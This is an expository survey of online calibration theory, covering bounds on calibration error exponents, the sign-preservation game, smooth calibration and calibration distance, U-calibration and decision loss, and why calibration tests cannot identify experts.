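For more than twenty years, the best known bounds on the exponent of $T$ in the calibration error were 2/3 from above and 1/2 from below. Foster and Vohra established the upper bound in 1998 with a randomised forecaster. The lower bound comes from fair coin flips, where even a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair ends up with an error of order $\sqrt T$. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to 0.528 in 2020. In a paper posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Dagan and colleagues raised it to 0.54389 and brought the upper bound below 2/3, though they did not work out by how much. Dai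 and Fishelson found the first explicit upper bound below 2/3, 0.662942288, in October 2026. Ji and Gu still listed 0.54389 as the best lower bound in November 2026. The gap has narrowed from 0.167 to 0.119 since 1998, and more than nine-tenths of that progress has come from better lower bounds.

### The exponents in numbers

The table gives the total error for each exponent, with the error per forecast in brackets. It sets every hidden constant to 1.

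| Bound | Exponent | $T=20$ | $T=1{,}000$ | $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable (1998) | 2/3 | 7.4 (37%) | 100 (10%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Achievable (2026) | 0.66294 | 7.3 (36%) | 97 (9.7%) | 9,500 (0.95%) |
| Unavoidable (2024) | 0.54389 | 5.1 (26%) | 43 (4.3%) | 1,830 (0.18%) |
| Unavoidable (2020) | 0.528 | 4.9 (24%) | 38 (3.8%) | 1,470 (0.15%) |
| Unavoidable (fair coins) | 1/2 | 4.5 (22%) | 32 (3.2%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |

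Only the top row can be read literally, because Hart's proof gives a bound of exactly $T^{2/3}$. In the other rows, the constants matter a lot. For example, a forecaster who says 50% for each of twenty fair tosses misses by 1.8 heads on average, not 4.5. The constant in Dai and Fishelson's proof is larger than $10^{20}$, so their bound improves on $T^{2/3}$ only when $T$ has more than 5,000 digits. At a million forecasts, it adds nothing to Hart's guarantee of 10,000.

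Over 20 forecasts, about the length of a conversation, the guarantee allows an error of 37 percentage points per forecast, while simply forecasting 50% every time keeps the error to at most 50 points. Reducing the guaranteed error to five points takes 8,000 forecasts, and one point takes a million. The newer exponent hardly changes this, because halving the error per forecast takes 7.8 times as many forecasts instead of eight.

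### Why fair coins are hard to beat

Noise at one forecast value cannot cancel noise at another, so to cause more error than a fair coin does, an adversary should try to make the forecaster use many different values. Suppose he divides a million rounds into 100 stretches of 10,000 and gives the event a 1% chance in the first stretch, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who states the true chance every time ends with an error of about 3,100. She can reduce that to about 330 by forecasting 50.5%, the average chance over the whole sequence, in every round.

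The forecaster can also cancel out old errors. Suppose she has forecast 50% through a long run of fair coin flips, and the event has happened more than half the time. If the adversary then stops the event from happening for a while, she can keep forecasting 50%, though she knows it is wrong, until the event's overall frequency across those forecasts falls to 50%. Qiao and Valiant call this a cover-up. Because of it, an error the adversary has already forced may not last to the end of the game.

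Early stopping works against the forecaster who always says 50.5%. After the first 25 stretches she has forecast about 126,000 events, and only about 32,500 have happened. If the adversary withholds the event from then on, the shortfall of almost 94,000 can only grow. The same method works against any forecaster. When the total error reaches $B$, either the surpluses or the shortfalls make up at least half of it. The adversary can keep the larger of the two from shrinking, so an error of at least $B/2$ remains at the end. He therefore only needs the error to be large at some point during the game.

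To prevent cover-ups, Qiao and Valiant's adversary chooses each new chance of the event based on the errors so far, which they call sidestepping. Suppose the adversary starts with a run of fair flips. If the event happened more than half the time when the forecast was 50%, the adversary raises its chance to 75%, where forecasting 50% again would on average increase the surplus. If it happened less than half the time, the adversary lowers the chance to 25%. After a stretch at 75%, the adversary moves to 87.5% or 62.5% in the same way. This stops the forecaster from cancelling earlier errors, but each move halves the range of chances the adversary can still use. After about twenty moves, the range is narrower than one part in a million, and the forecaster can use a single forecast for all of it with almost no error. Twenty stretches are too few to help the adversary much, and the error rises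 only from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. A stronger adversary has to use many more stretches and accept that the forecaster will cover up some of the errors.

### A game of plus and minus signs

Qiao and Valiant turned the question of how many errors the adversary can preserve into a board game called sign preservation. The board is a row of empty cells, each standing for a probability of the event, rising from left to right. The pointer, playing the adversary, chooses an empty cell, and the labeler, playing the forecaster, puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus stands for a surplus of events at that probability, and a minus for a shortfall. Each new sign removes all minuses to its left and all pluses to its right. The pointer tries to finish with as many signs on the board as possible, and the labeler with as few.

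The removal rule models the cover-up. Suppose cell 2 represents a 40% chance and contains a plus. When the true chance is 20%, the forecaster can reduce a surplus at 40% by repeating that forecast, so a move to the left of the plus removes it. When the true chance is 60%, repeating the forecast adds to the surplus, so a move to the right leaves the plus in place.

In the original game, the pointer may choose each cell only once. Dagan and colleagues introduced a version with reuse, in which the pointer may return to a cell after its sign is removed, and the labeler decides which of the eligible signs to remove. Here is a short game with reuse on four cells, in which the labeler always removes every sign the rules allow.

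| Round | Cell chosen | Sign removed | Sign placed | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none | plus | · + · · |
| 2 | 3 | none | minus | · + − · |
| 3 | 4 | minus in cell 3 | plus | · + · + |
| 4 | 3 | plus in cell 4 | minus | · + − · |
| 5 | 1 | plus in cell 2 | minus | − · − · |

After five moves, two signs remain. Round 4 would break the rules of the original game because the pointer had already used cell 3. The labeler's choice in round 2 mattered because a plus in cell 3 would have let the pointer take cell 4 next without removing anything, for a total of three signs. Checking every position shows that a careful labeler never has to leave more than two signs on four cells, however long the game lasts.

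The pointer can save more signs on a larger board. On seven cells, he can save three signs in three rounds with a binary search. He starts in the middle, then moves to the middle of the remaining cells on the right after a plus, or on the left after a minus. This is the same strategy the sidestepping adversary uses. In general, it saves $t$ signs on $2^t-1$ cells, so 255 cells are enough to save eight.

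### From surviving signs to calibration error

Qiao and Valiant's adversary simulates this game while facing a real forecaster. The adversary follows a good strategy for the pointer and turns each round into a long stretch of forecasts, during which the event occurs with the probability assigned to the chosen cell.

If many of the forecaster's forecasts in a stretch stray from the true chance and fall outside the chosen cell's range, each is off by at least order $1/k$ on a board of $k$ cells. Either the total error was already large when the stretch began, or these misses make it large, and the adversary can stop early and freeze half of it. If she mostly stays within the range, random noise still leaves an error of about the square root of the stretch's length. The adversary then makes the labeler's move as well, entering the sign on the board that matches whether this error is a surplus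 or a shortfall. If that sign survives to the end of the game, the true chance in every later stretch was on the side where repeating the old forecasts increases the error on average, so the error survives too.

If $s$ rounds leave $m$ signs, the surviving errors add up to about $m\sqrt{T/s}$. More cells allow more signs, but the cells are narrower, so the forecaster incurs less error by straying outside one. With a million forecasts, and ignoring constants, a binary search on 63 cells leaves six signs, whose errors total about 2,400, while a forecaster who strays for a whole stretch incurs an error of about 2,600. With 255 cells, the errors from the eight signs total about 2,800, but straying adds only about 490. The adversary can guarantee at most the smaller error, so 255 cells are too many for this horizon.

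With longer horizons he can use larger boards, but a binary search saves only one more sign each time the board doubles. Qiao and Valiant save more by replacing each cell of a 255-cell board with another 255-cell board, and repeating this as often as the horizon allows. When an inner game ends, the pointer enters the majority sign among its survivors in the outer cell. At least half of the inner survivors match that sign and survive as long as it does. All the inner survivors from the last of the eight outer rounds remain. Each level of nesting therefore multiplies the number of rounds by 8 and the number of surviving signs by at least $7\cdot\frac12+1=4.5$.

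If a board of $k$ cells and $k^\alpha$ rounds leaves $k^\beta$ signs, the best choice of $k$ gives an error with exponent

$$\frac{2\beta+1}{\alpha+2\beta+2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The nested boards have $\alpha\approx0.375$ and $\beta\approx0.271$, which gives 0.528. Even a pointer who could save a fixed share of all signs on a board with as many rounds as cells, so that $\alpha=\beta=1$, would get only 3/5 out of this formula.

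Dagan and colleagues removed that limit. Their adversary also tracks errors that build up outside the chosen cell, on the sides where a cover-up would otherwise be possible. When these errors grow large enough, the adversary ends the stretch and enters a sign for them. The exponent becomes $(\beta+1)/(\alpha+2)$, which reaches 2/3 when $\alpha=\beta=1$. Even with Qiao and Valiant's nested boards, this formula would give 0.535.

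The rest of the improvement to 0.54389 comes from a new strategy in which the pointer chooses cells without looking at the signs. The simplest interesting case has four cells and two rounds. The pointer tosses a coin to choose between the two middle cells, then tosses again in the next round to choose between the two outer ones. A plus placed in the first round survives if the second move goes to the far right, and a minus survives if it goes to the far left, so the chance of survival is one half whichever sign the labeler picks. Larger versions use far more rounds and accept a lower chance of survival for each sign, and the best compromise between the number of rounds and that chance gives the new exponent.

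A pointer who ignores the signs can choose all his moves before the game starts. The adversary built on him is then oblivious, meaning that he can fix every outcome in advance. Qiao and Valiant's adversary had to react to the forecasts, both to choose cells and to stop early, though they conjectured that random choices could replace these reactions. Before Dagan and colleagues, no known oblivious adversary could force a calibration error above order $\sqrt T$. Theirs forces as much error as any adaptive adversary devised since. So a user who cannot see the assistant's replies, or who settles all the outcomes beforehand, is not obviously a weaker opponent in the long run.

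### From the game to a better forecaster

Dagan and colleagues also used the game in the opposite direction, turning a good strategy for the labeler into a forecaster. They started from Hart's proof, in which the forecaster knows the chance of the event each time and rounds it to a grid. If she could offset most of the rounding error later, she could use a coarser grid, which would reduce the noise.

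She does this by playing as the labeler in a set of simulated games. Each cell now covers a short interval of chances. When the chance of the event falls in an empty cell, the labeler's strategy chooses a sign for it. After a plus, the forecaster states a value at or just below the bottom of the interval to build up a small surplus. After a minus, she states a value at or just above the top to build up a small shortfall. Later, when the chance falls on the side where an old error can shrink, she repeats the old value until the error is nearly gone. When a cell reaches its error limit, she moves on to another game with a higher limit or narrower intervals. At the end, the only large errors left are in cells whose signs are still on the board.

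If the labeler can hold the number of surviving signs on $n$ cells after $n$ rounds to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, the forecaster can achieve a calibration error with exponent at most $\frac23-\frac{\varepsilon}{18}$. If the pointer can always save a fixed share of the $n$ signs, no forecaster can do better than an exponent of 2/3, apart from logarithmic factors. Dagan and colleagues had therefore reduced the question of whether any forecaster could beat the 1998 rate to the question of how many signs the pointer could save.

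They answered it with a recursive strategy. The labeler removes every sign that the rules allow and splits the board into two halves, each of which follows the same strategy on a smaller scale. The aim is to show that at most about $n^\alpha t^\beta$ signs of each kind survive $t$ rounds, for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to less than 1. If the two halves get $t/2$ rounds each, simply adding their survivors gives

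$$2\left(\frac n2\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac t2\right)^{\beta}=2^{1-\alpha-\beta}\,n^\alpha t^\beta,$$

which is slightly too many. The labeler has to save a fixed percentage at every split, and how she does it depends on where the pointer plays:

- If the pointer spends much more time in one half than in the other, the sum is smaller to begin with, because $t^\beta$ grows more and more slowly as $t$ increases.
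- If he keeps crossing between the halves, each move to the right removes the minuses on the left, and each move to the left removes the pluses on the right.
- If he plays on the left for a long time and then stays on the right, the crossing removes the minuses on the left, but the pluses there are out of reach. The labeler responds by favouring minuses on the right. She can afford the extra minuses because the ones on the left have gone, and fewer new pluses join those that remain.

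The labeler cannot know in advance when the pointer will cross for the last time. She guesses, and whenever a guess is too short, she starts again with a longer one.

Dai and Fishelson simplified this strategy from four phases to two, which made it practical to search for the best settings by computer. They found settings with $\varepsilon\approx0.0343$. They also cut the number of simulated games from order $(\log T)^2$ to order $\log T$ and made better use of the bound on survivors, so that the exponent became

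$$\frac23-\frac{\varepsilon}{9+6\varepsilon}\approx0.66294.$$

With the older conversion, the same $\varepsilon$ would have given about 0.6648, so roughly half of the improvement on 2/3 comes from the new conversion. Further tuning would gain little, since the best settings their search found would lower the exponent by only about six billionths more. A substantially better rate will need a different strategy for the labeler or a different way of using that strategy.

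Both papers' proofs end by applying the minimax theorem, as Hart's did, so they too show only that a suitable forecaster exists. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) instead constructs a forecaster that runs in polynomial time and whose calibration error grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$.

Even completely solving the sign game might not determine the best exponent for calibration, because the conversions in the two directions do not quite match. For example, if about $n^{0.9}$ signs survived under perfect play on $n$ cells with $n$ rounds, the current conversions would show only that the exponent is between about 0.63 and 0.66.

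## Which weaker forms of calibration are easier to keep?

Smooth calibration and calibration distance, two measures that treat nearly equal forecasts as the same, are easier to keep than ordinary calibration. A forecaster can keep the total error to order $\sqrt T$ without randomising, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. But neither measure protects people who act on a sharp threshold, such as someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50%. Other measures do protect them, at rates close to $\sqrt T$, but the forecaster then needs random draws that the adversary can't see.

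### A flaw in the ordinary error

The ordinary calibration error can change enormously when the forecasts barely change. Suppose an event happens in 500 of 1,000 rounds and the forecaster says 50% every time, so her error is zero. She then adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, saying 50.0001% in the first round, 50.0002% in the second, and so on. No two forecasts are now equal, so each round is its own group and adds about 0.5 to the error. The total rises to about 500, although the new forecasts are just as useful as the old ones.

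Sorting the forecasts into bins, such as 45% to 55%, removes this jump but creates new ones at the bin edges. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) adds that researchers don't agree on how to choose the bins.

### Two measures that ignore tiny differences

Smooth calibration uses weights instead of bins. A test function $f$ gives every forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights must change slowly: if two forecasts differ by 0.01, their weights can differ by at most 0.01. The smooth calibration error is the largest weighted sum of misses that any such function can produce,

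$$\mathrm{smCE}(T)=\max_f\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(a_t-p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the forecast and $a_t$ the outcome. Without the limit on how fast the weights change, the best choice would be +1 wherever there is a surplus of events and −1 wherever there is a shortfall, and the sum would equal the ordinary error. With the limit, a surplus at one value and a shortfall at a neighbouring value largely cancel.

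Foster and Hart give an example with 300 days of weather. The forecaster gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on the other 100, of which 80 are rainy. Her ordinary calibration error is about 100, but her smooth calibration error is only about 0.02, because the two forecasts are nearly equal and it rained on exactly 30% of the days overall (90 of 300).

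Calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts, made after the fact, that would leave them perfectly calibrated. In the weather example, the forecaster could change all 300 forecasts to 30%. Each would move by 0.0001, so the distance is at most 0.03. The distance never exceeds the ordinary error, because she can always replace each forecast value with the fraction of times the event happened when she gave that forecast, and the total change is then exactly the ordinary error.

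The two measures nearly coincide. If the forecaster could split a forecast and move the parts separately, the distance would lie between half and twice the smooth error. Moving whole forecasts can make the distance larger. Qiao and Zheng consider four rounds, which we can fill in with forecasts of 49%, 49%, 51% and 51%, where the event happens once at each value. Four outcomes can't produce a frequency of 49%, so the smallest correction moves every forecast to 50%, for a distance of 0.04. With splitting, she could move 2% of the 49% forecast where the event happened up to 51%, and 2% of the 51% forecast where it didn't down to 49%, for a distance of 0.0008. Wang and Yang (2026) prove in *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* that over $T$ rounds this difference never exceeds order $T^{1/3}$ and sometimes reaches it, which is too small to affect a rate of $\sqrt T$.

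### Forecasts that the adversary may see first

These measures give much smaller errors than the ordinary one against the adversary who reverses every forecast. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49% and 51% for $T$ rounds, and the adversary makes the event happen after every 49% and prevents it after every 51%. Each forecast misses by 0.51, so the ordinary error is $0.51T$. The surplus of events at 49% and the shortfall at 51% are each $0.255T$. The smooth error can give them weights that differ by only 0.02, so they nearly cancel and the error is about $0.005T$. The calibration distance is at most $0.01T$, because the event happens in half the rounds and moving every forecast by 0.01, to 50%, would make them perfectly calibrated. If she alternates between 49.99% and 50.01% instead, both figures fall by a factor of 100. They still grow in proportion to $T$ for any fixed spacing, so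 she needs a narrower spacing to keep them small over a longer horizon.

That handles only one adversary. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster found a deterministic procedure that works against every adversary for weak calibration, a closely related notion. Foster and Hart did the same for smooth calibration in 2018, with a procedure that uses only a fixed number of recent rounds. An adversary can already predict what a deterministic forecaster will say, so the guarantee still holds if the forecasts leak.

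Some forecasts influence what they predict. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of drivers who will take the motorway, and drivers read the forecast before choosing a route. If a forecast of $c$ leads a share of $0.9-0.8c$ to take it, the only forecast that comes true is 50%. Foster and Hart show that a smoothly calibrated forecaster must, in most rounds, give a forecast close to one that would come true. Such a forecast always exists when people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast. Oakes's example has none because the reaction in it jumps.

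Qiao and Zheng used the minimax theorem to prove that some forecaster keeps the expected calibration distance to order $\sqrt T$, but finding that forecaster would require solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in $T$. Within months, *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gave a deterministic method that a person could run by hand.

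Their method follows an imaginary forecaster with an unfair advantage: she names two neighbouring values on the grid $0,\frac1m,\frac2m,\dots,1$ before the outcome, and chooses between them afterwards. The real forecaster keeps a record of the imaginary one's surpluses and shortfalls and ignores her own. In each round:

1. Find two neighbouring values where the imaginary forecaster has no shortfall at the lower one and no surplus at the upper one.
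2. State either of them.
3. After the outcome, enter the upper value in the imaginary record if the event happened, and the lower value if it did not.

A suitable pair always exists, for much the same reason as in Foster's method. The table shows a game on the grid 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100%. The forecaster takes the lowest suitable pair and states its lower value. The adversary sees this forecast and reverses it.

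| Round | Pair | Forecast stated | Event? | Imaginary forecast | Imaginary record at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25% | 0% | yes | 25% | surplus 0.75 |
| 2 | 25%, 50% | 25% | yes | 50% | surplus 0.5 |
| 3 | 50%, 75% | 50% | no | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 25%, 50% | 25% | yes | 50% | surplus 0.5 |
| 5 | 50%, 75% | 50% | no | 50% | 0 |

From then on, rounds 4 and 5 repeat. After 16 rounds, the real forecaster's ordinary error is 10.5, which is very high. But the imaginary forecaster said 25% once and 50% fifteen times, and her error is only 1.25. The real forecaster's forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by 2.25 in total, so the real forecaster's calibration distance is at most 1.25 + 2.25 = 3.5.

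The general proof has the same two parts. When the event happens, the imaginary forecaster adds a surplus to a value that has none, and when it doesn't, she adds a shortfall to a value that has none. Her record at each value therefore never strays from zero by more than one event, and her error over all $m+1$ values is at most $m+1$. The real forecast is never more than $\frac1m$ away from the imaginary one, which adds at most $\frac Tm$. Choosing $m=\sqrt T$ gives

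$$\frac Tm+m+1=2\sqrt T+1.$$

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just on average. A forecaster who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can again restart whenever the number of rounds doubles, as in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024).

Over a million forecasts, the distance is at most 2,001, or 0.2 percentage points per forecast, compared with one point for Hart's guarantee on the ordinary error. Guaranteeing a distance of at most five points per forecast takes about 1,640 forecasts, compared with 8,000 for the ordinary error. Over 20 forecasts, the guarantee still allows almost 50 points, which is no real improvement on saying 50% every time.

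### Why the error must grow as fast as $\sqrt T$

Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster facing fair coin tosses can keep the expected calibration distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$, even though the number of heads typically differs from $T/2$ by order $\sqrt T$. Coin tosses therefore don't prove that no forecaster can do better than $\sqrt T$, because she can correct the difference while adding little error. Suppose that after 500,000 of a million tosses there are 300 more heads than she forecast. If she now forecasts 50.1% instead of 50%, the surplus falls by 0.001 per toss on average and is gone after about 300,000 tosses. These forecasts build up a shortfall of about 300 at 50.1%, but the weights at 50% and 50.1% can differ by at most 0.001, so the correction adds only about 0.3 to the smooth error. She reaches the $(\log T)^{3/2}$ bound by repeating this over shorter and shorter stretches.

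She does this by saying 50.1% when she knows the chance is 50%. Qiao and Zheng regard this incentive to misreport as a weakness of calibration distance, though they note that even perfect calibration can require a forecaster to lie.

An adversary can do better if he is allowed to stop tossing early and repeat one outcome for the rest of the game. The forecaster must then make larger corrections, because she has to keep the surplus small throughout the game and not only at the end. In a stretch of $T^{2/3}$ tosses, chance alone produces a surplus or shortfall of order $T^{1/3}$. To cancel it within the stretch, she must shift her forecasts by about $T^{-1/3}$. This adds the number of tosses times the square of the shift to her error, which is about 1 per stretch. There are $T^{1/3}$ such stretches, which gives Qiao and Zheng's lower bound of order $T^{1/3}$.

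Ji and Gu raised it to $\sqrt T$ in November 2026, with a proof whose ideas came partly from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Their adversary makes corrections more expensive by moving the chance of the event with the accumulated error. Let $S$ be the surplus so far, counted as negative if it is a shortfall. He sets the chance to

$$q=\frac12+\frac{3S}{4\sqrt T}$$

until the surplus or shortfall reaches $\frac13\sqrt T$. In a game of a million rounds that limit is about 333, and a surplus of 100 raises the chance to 57.5%. To bring this surplus down, the forecaster has to say more than 57.5%, so she must move further from 50% than the true chance already is.

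If the surplus or shortfall reaches the limit, the adversary repeats whichever outcome preserves it. The smooth error is then at least $\frac13\sqrt T$, which follows from using a test function that gives every forecast the same weight.

If it never reaches the limit, the forecaster must have been making corrections. Suppose she states $q+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ may vary from round to round, and that $S$ ends near zero. Chance alone raises $S^2$ by $q(1-q)$ per round on average, which is at least 3/16 because $q$ stays between 25% and 75%. Her correction lowers it by $2\varepsilon S$, so $\varepsilon S$ must average at least 3/32. Now take the test function $f(p)=\frac12-p$. In each round it collects, on average,

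$$\varepsilon\left(q-\tfrac12\right)+\varepsilon^2\;\ge\;\frac{3}{4\sqrt T}\,\varepsilon S.$$

Over $T$ rounds this totals at least $\frac{9}{128}\sqrt T$. Against fair coins, the first term on the left would be zero and only the tiny $\varepsilon^2$ would remain, which is why corrections added so little error there. If a surplus or shortfall remains at the end, a slightly different test function covers it too.

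After allowing for games that sometimes reach the limit and sometimes don't, Ji and Gu get a smooth error of at least $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, the smooth error is at least 58 and the calibration distance at least 29. The upper bound of 2,001 is far larger, but both bounds grow at the same rate. Randomising doesn't help the forecaster here. The test functions in the proof have at least as large an expected total on random forecasts as on the averages of those forecasts, so an oblivious adversary who plans against the averages can force the same error.

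### Protecting people who act on the forecasts

A forecaster can score well on smooth calibration even when acting on its forecasts is worse than ignoring them. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says 49.99% before every rainy day and 50.01% before every dry one. Anyone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% gets it wrong every day. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, show that however small the smooth calibration error, a decision-maker can lose 1 per round by trusting forecasts that would lead to no loss if reinterpreted.

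Several researchers have defined calibration by its effect on people who act on forecasts. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider someone who always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. Her regret is how much more she would have earned if the forecaster had stated the event's overall frequency every time. The U-calibration error is the largest regret any such person could have, whatever her available actions, as long as her payoffs are bounded. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised forecaster that keeps this error to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ forecasts.

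Stating the frequency so far does not achieve this. Suppose someone carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50%, and the weather alternates between rain and sun, starting with rain. A forecaster who begins at 50% and then states the frequency so far will say 50%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on. Her reader leaves the umbrella at home on every rainy day and carries it on every dry one, while someone who never carried it would be right half the time. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) add random noise of order $1/\sqrt t$ to the frequency in round $t$, so that the adversary can't tell which side of the threshold the forecast will fall on. For yes-or-no events, this keeps every reader's regret to order $\sqrt T$. It also keeps the regret in Brier score to order $\log T$, where earlier U-calibration methods could incur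 $\sqrt T$. With fresh noise in every round, the guarantee extends to adaptive adversaries.

U-calibration guarantees only that following the forecasts is about as good as knowing the overall frequency. The miscalibrated forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one has a U-calibration error of zero. Someone who acts only when the chance of rain is above 80% would never act on her forecasts, but would have gained by learning that 75% means certain rain.

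Hu and Wu (2024) measure this missed gain in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 would gain if each forecast value were replaced with the actual frequency at that value. It is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts. Hu and Wu give a randomised forecaster that keeps the total loss over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt T\log T$. This gives a decision-maker a stronger guarantee, that she could not have done much better even by changing her decisions according to a rule such as "leave the umbrella at home whenever I would have carried it".

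This rate is faster than any possible rate for the ordinary error because a miss harms a decision-maker only if it changes her action. Suppose a forecaster says 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% equally often, and each forecast is five points too high. The forecaster's ordinary error is 0.05 per forecast. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more makes the wrong choice only at 50%, when the true frequency is 45%. She is right on 45% of those days instead of 55%, and because they make up one day in nine, her average loss is about 0.011.

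But calibration decision loss is hard to measure. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. She almost surely never repeats a forecast, so in any sample the observed frequency at each value is a single outcome, 0 or 1. Her measured loss is at least 1/9, no matter how large the sample. If decision-makers agree to round the forecasts before acting on them, an evaluator can bound their losses from a finite sample.

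Step calibration, from Qiao and Zhao's *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), is simpler to compute. For each cut-off, the signed errors of all forecasts at or below it are added up. The step calibration error is the largest of these totals in absolute value. This matches how people use forecasts, since someone who acts on a threshold treats all the forecasts on one side of it alike. A randomised forecaster can keep the expected error to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ against adaptive adversaries, and every decision-maker's regret, in the U-calibration sense, is at most a constant multiple of the error. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a close relative, cutoff calibration, which has a somewhat stronger guarantee: no reader could have done much better by adjusting the forecasts in any way that preserves their order.

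Qiao and Zhao also found a conflict between protecting decision-makers and rewarding honesty. They considered measures that limit every decision-maker's regret and assign an error of at most order $\sqrt T$ to a forecaster who predicts 50% for each of $T$ fair coin tosses. On any such measure, a forecaster who states the true chances can get an error of order $T$ in situations where misstating them would give an error of only order $\sqrt T$. The conflict largely disappears if the true chances contain a little random variation and the evaluator computes the step calibration error on randomly chosen subsets of the rounds.

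These rates apply to yes-or-no events. With many possible outcomes, even ordinary calibration can take exponentially many rounds, as *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) notes.

### Decisions when the forecast leaks

None of these protections for decision-makers holds against an adversary who sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. If he makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, a person who carries an umbrella at 50% or more is wrong every day. Either always or never carrying it would have been right on at least half the days, so her regret, and therefore the U-calibration error, is at least $T/2$. Calibration decision loss is at least the U-calibration error, and step calibration error is at least a fixed fraction of it, so both also grow in proportion to $T$.

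A decision-maker can still protect herself by adding her own randomness. She takes forecasts with a small calibration distance, which the forecaster can guarantee despite the leak, and shifts each one by a random amount before acting on it. In the umbrella example, forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01% then give her almost the same chance of carrying the umbrella, and she is right about half the time.

Gopalan and colleagues show that if the forecasts lie an average distance $\delta$ from calibrated ones, then with a shift of up to $\sigma$ she loses at most order $\sigma+\delta/\sigma$ per decision relative to using those calibrated forecasts. The best choice, $\sigma=\sqrt\delta$, balances the two terms and limits the loss to order $\sqrt\delta$. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method that adjusts the forecasts one at a time, without using the outcomes, can guarantee a better rate.

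With the method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, $\delta$ is about $2/\sqrt T$. Over a million forecasts that is 0.002, so she should shift each forecast by up to about 4.5 percentage points. Her total loss is of order $T^{3/4}$, which is worse than the $T^{2/3}$ that ordinary calibration would give her. But this bound holds even if the adversary sees every forecast, as long as he can't see her random shifts.

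## Does a good calibration record show that the forecaster knows anything?

A good calibration record does not show that the forecaster knows anything about the subject. The randomised methods that guarantee calibration use only past forecasts and outcomes, so someone with no knowledge of the subject can use them to earn a good record on any sequence of events. This makes such records a poor way to find experts. Many other tests of a single forecaster have the same weakness. It is easier to compare forecasters by their accuracy than to test one alone, and accuracy also depends on how well they tell likely events from unlikely ones.

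### Calibrated and useless

Suppose a forecaster uses Foster's method with the ten midpoints 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and states the lowest one whenever several are in range. She faces V'yugin's adversary, who prevents the event if she is more likely than not to give a forecast above 50%, and otherwise makes it happen.

In the first ten rounds she forecasts each midpoint once. The event happens after all five low forecasts and none of the five high ones, so the low forecasts were too low and the high ones too high. The only neighbouring midpoints where the lower was too low and the upper too high are 45% and 55%, and she forecasts one of these two in every later round. In the long run the event happens about half the time at each, so her calibration error is about 0.05 per forecast. A finer grid would lower it.

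Yet a reader learns nothing from her forecasts, because the event is as likely after a forecast of 45% as after one of 55%. Someone who knew the adversary's rule and her odds could have predicted every outcome with certainty.

A bad record is more informative, because it reveals forecasters who are not choosing their forecasts to pass the calibration test. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

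### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, describes the search for better tests as "strategic hypothesis testing". It seems reasonable to require that a test reach a verdict after a finite number of events, and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are, pass with a probability of, say, at least 95%. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass any such test with the same 95% probability on every sequence of outcomes, by choosing her forecasts at random in a suitable way.

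The reason is easy to see with a single event. The test can fail only a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 5% or less, since otherwise it would fail too many experts, so anyone who says 50% passes. For longer sequences the proof uses a minimax theorem, as Hart's did, because a forecaster who knew the adversary's odds could pass by stating them. Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret doesn't help either, because a random choice among tests that pass a forecaster who states the true odds is itself such a test.

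Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives a simple example of how a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test. Suppose she must give a probability for every possible sequence of ten binary outcomes, and passes if the actual sequence is more probable under her forecast than under fair coin tosses. Fair tosses give each of the 1,024 sequences a probability of 1/1,024. She picks one sequence at random, gives it probability zero, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. She fails only if the sequence she picked occurs, so she has a 99.9% chance of passing whatever the actual sequence is.

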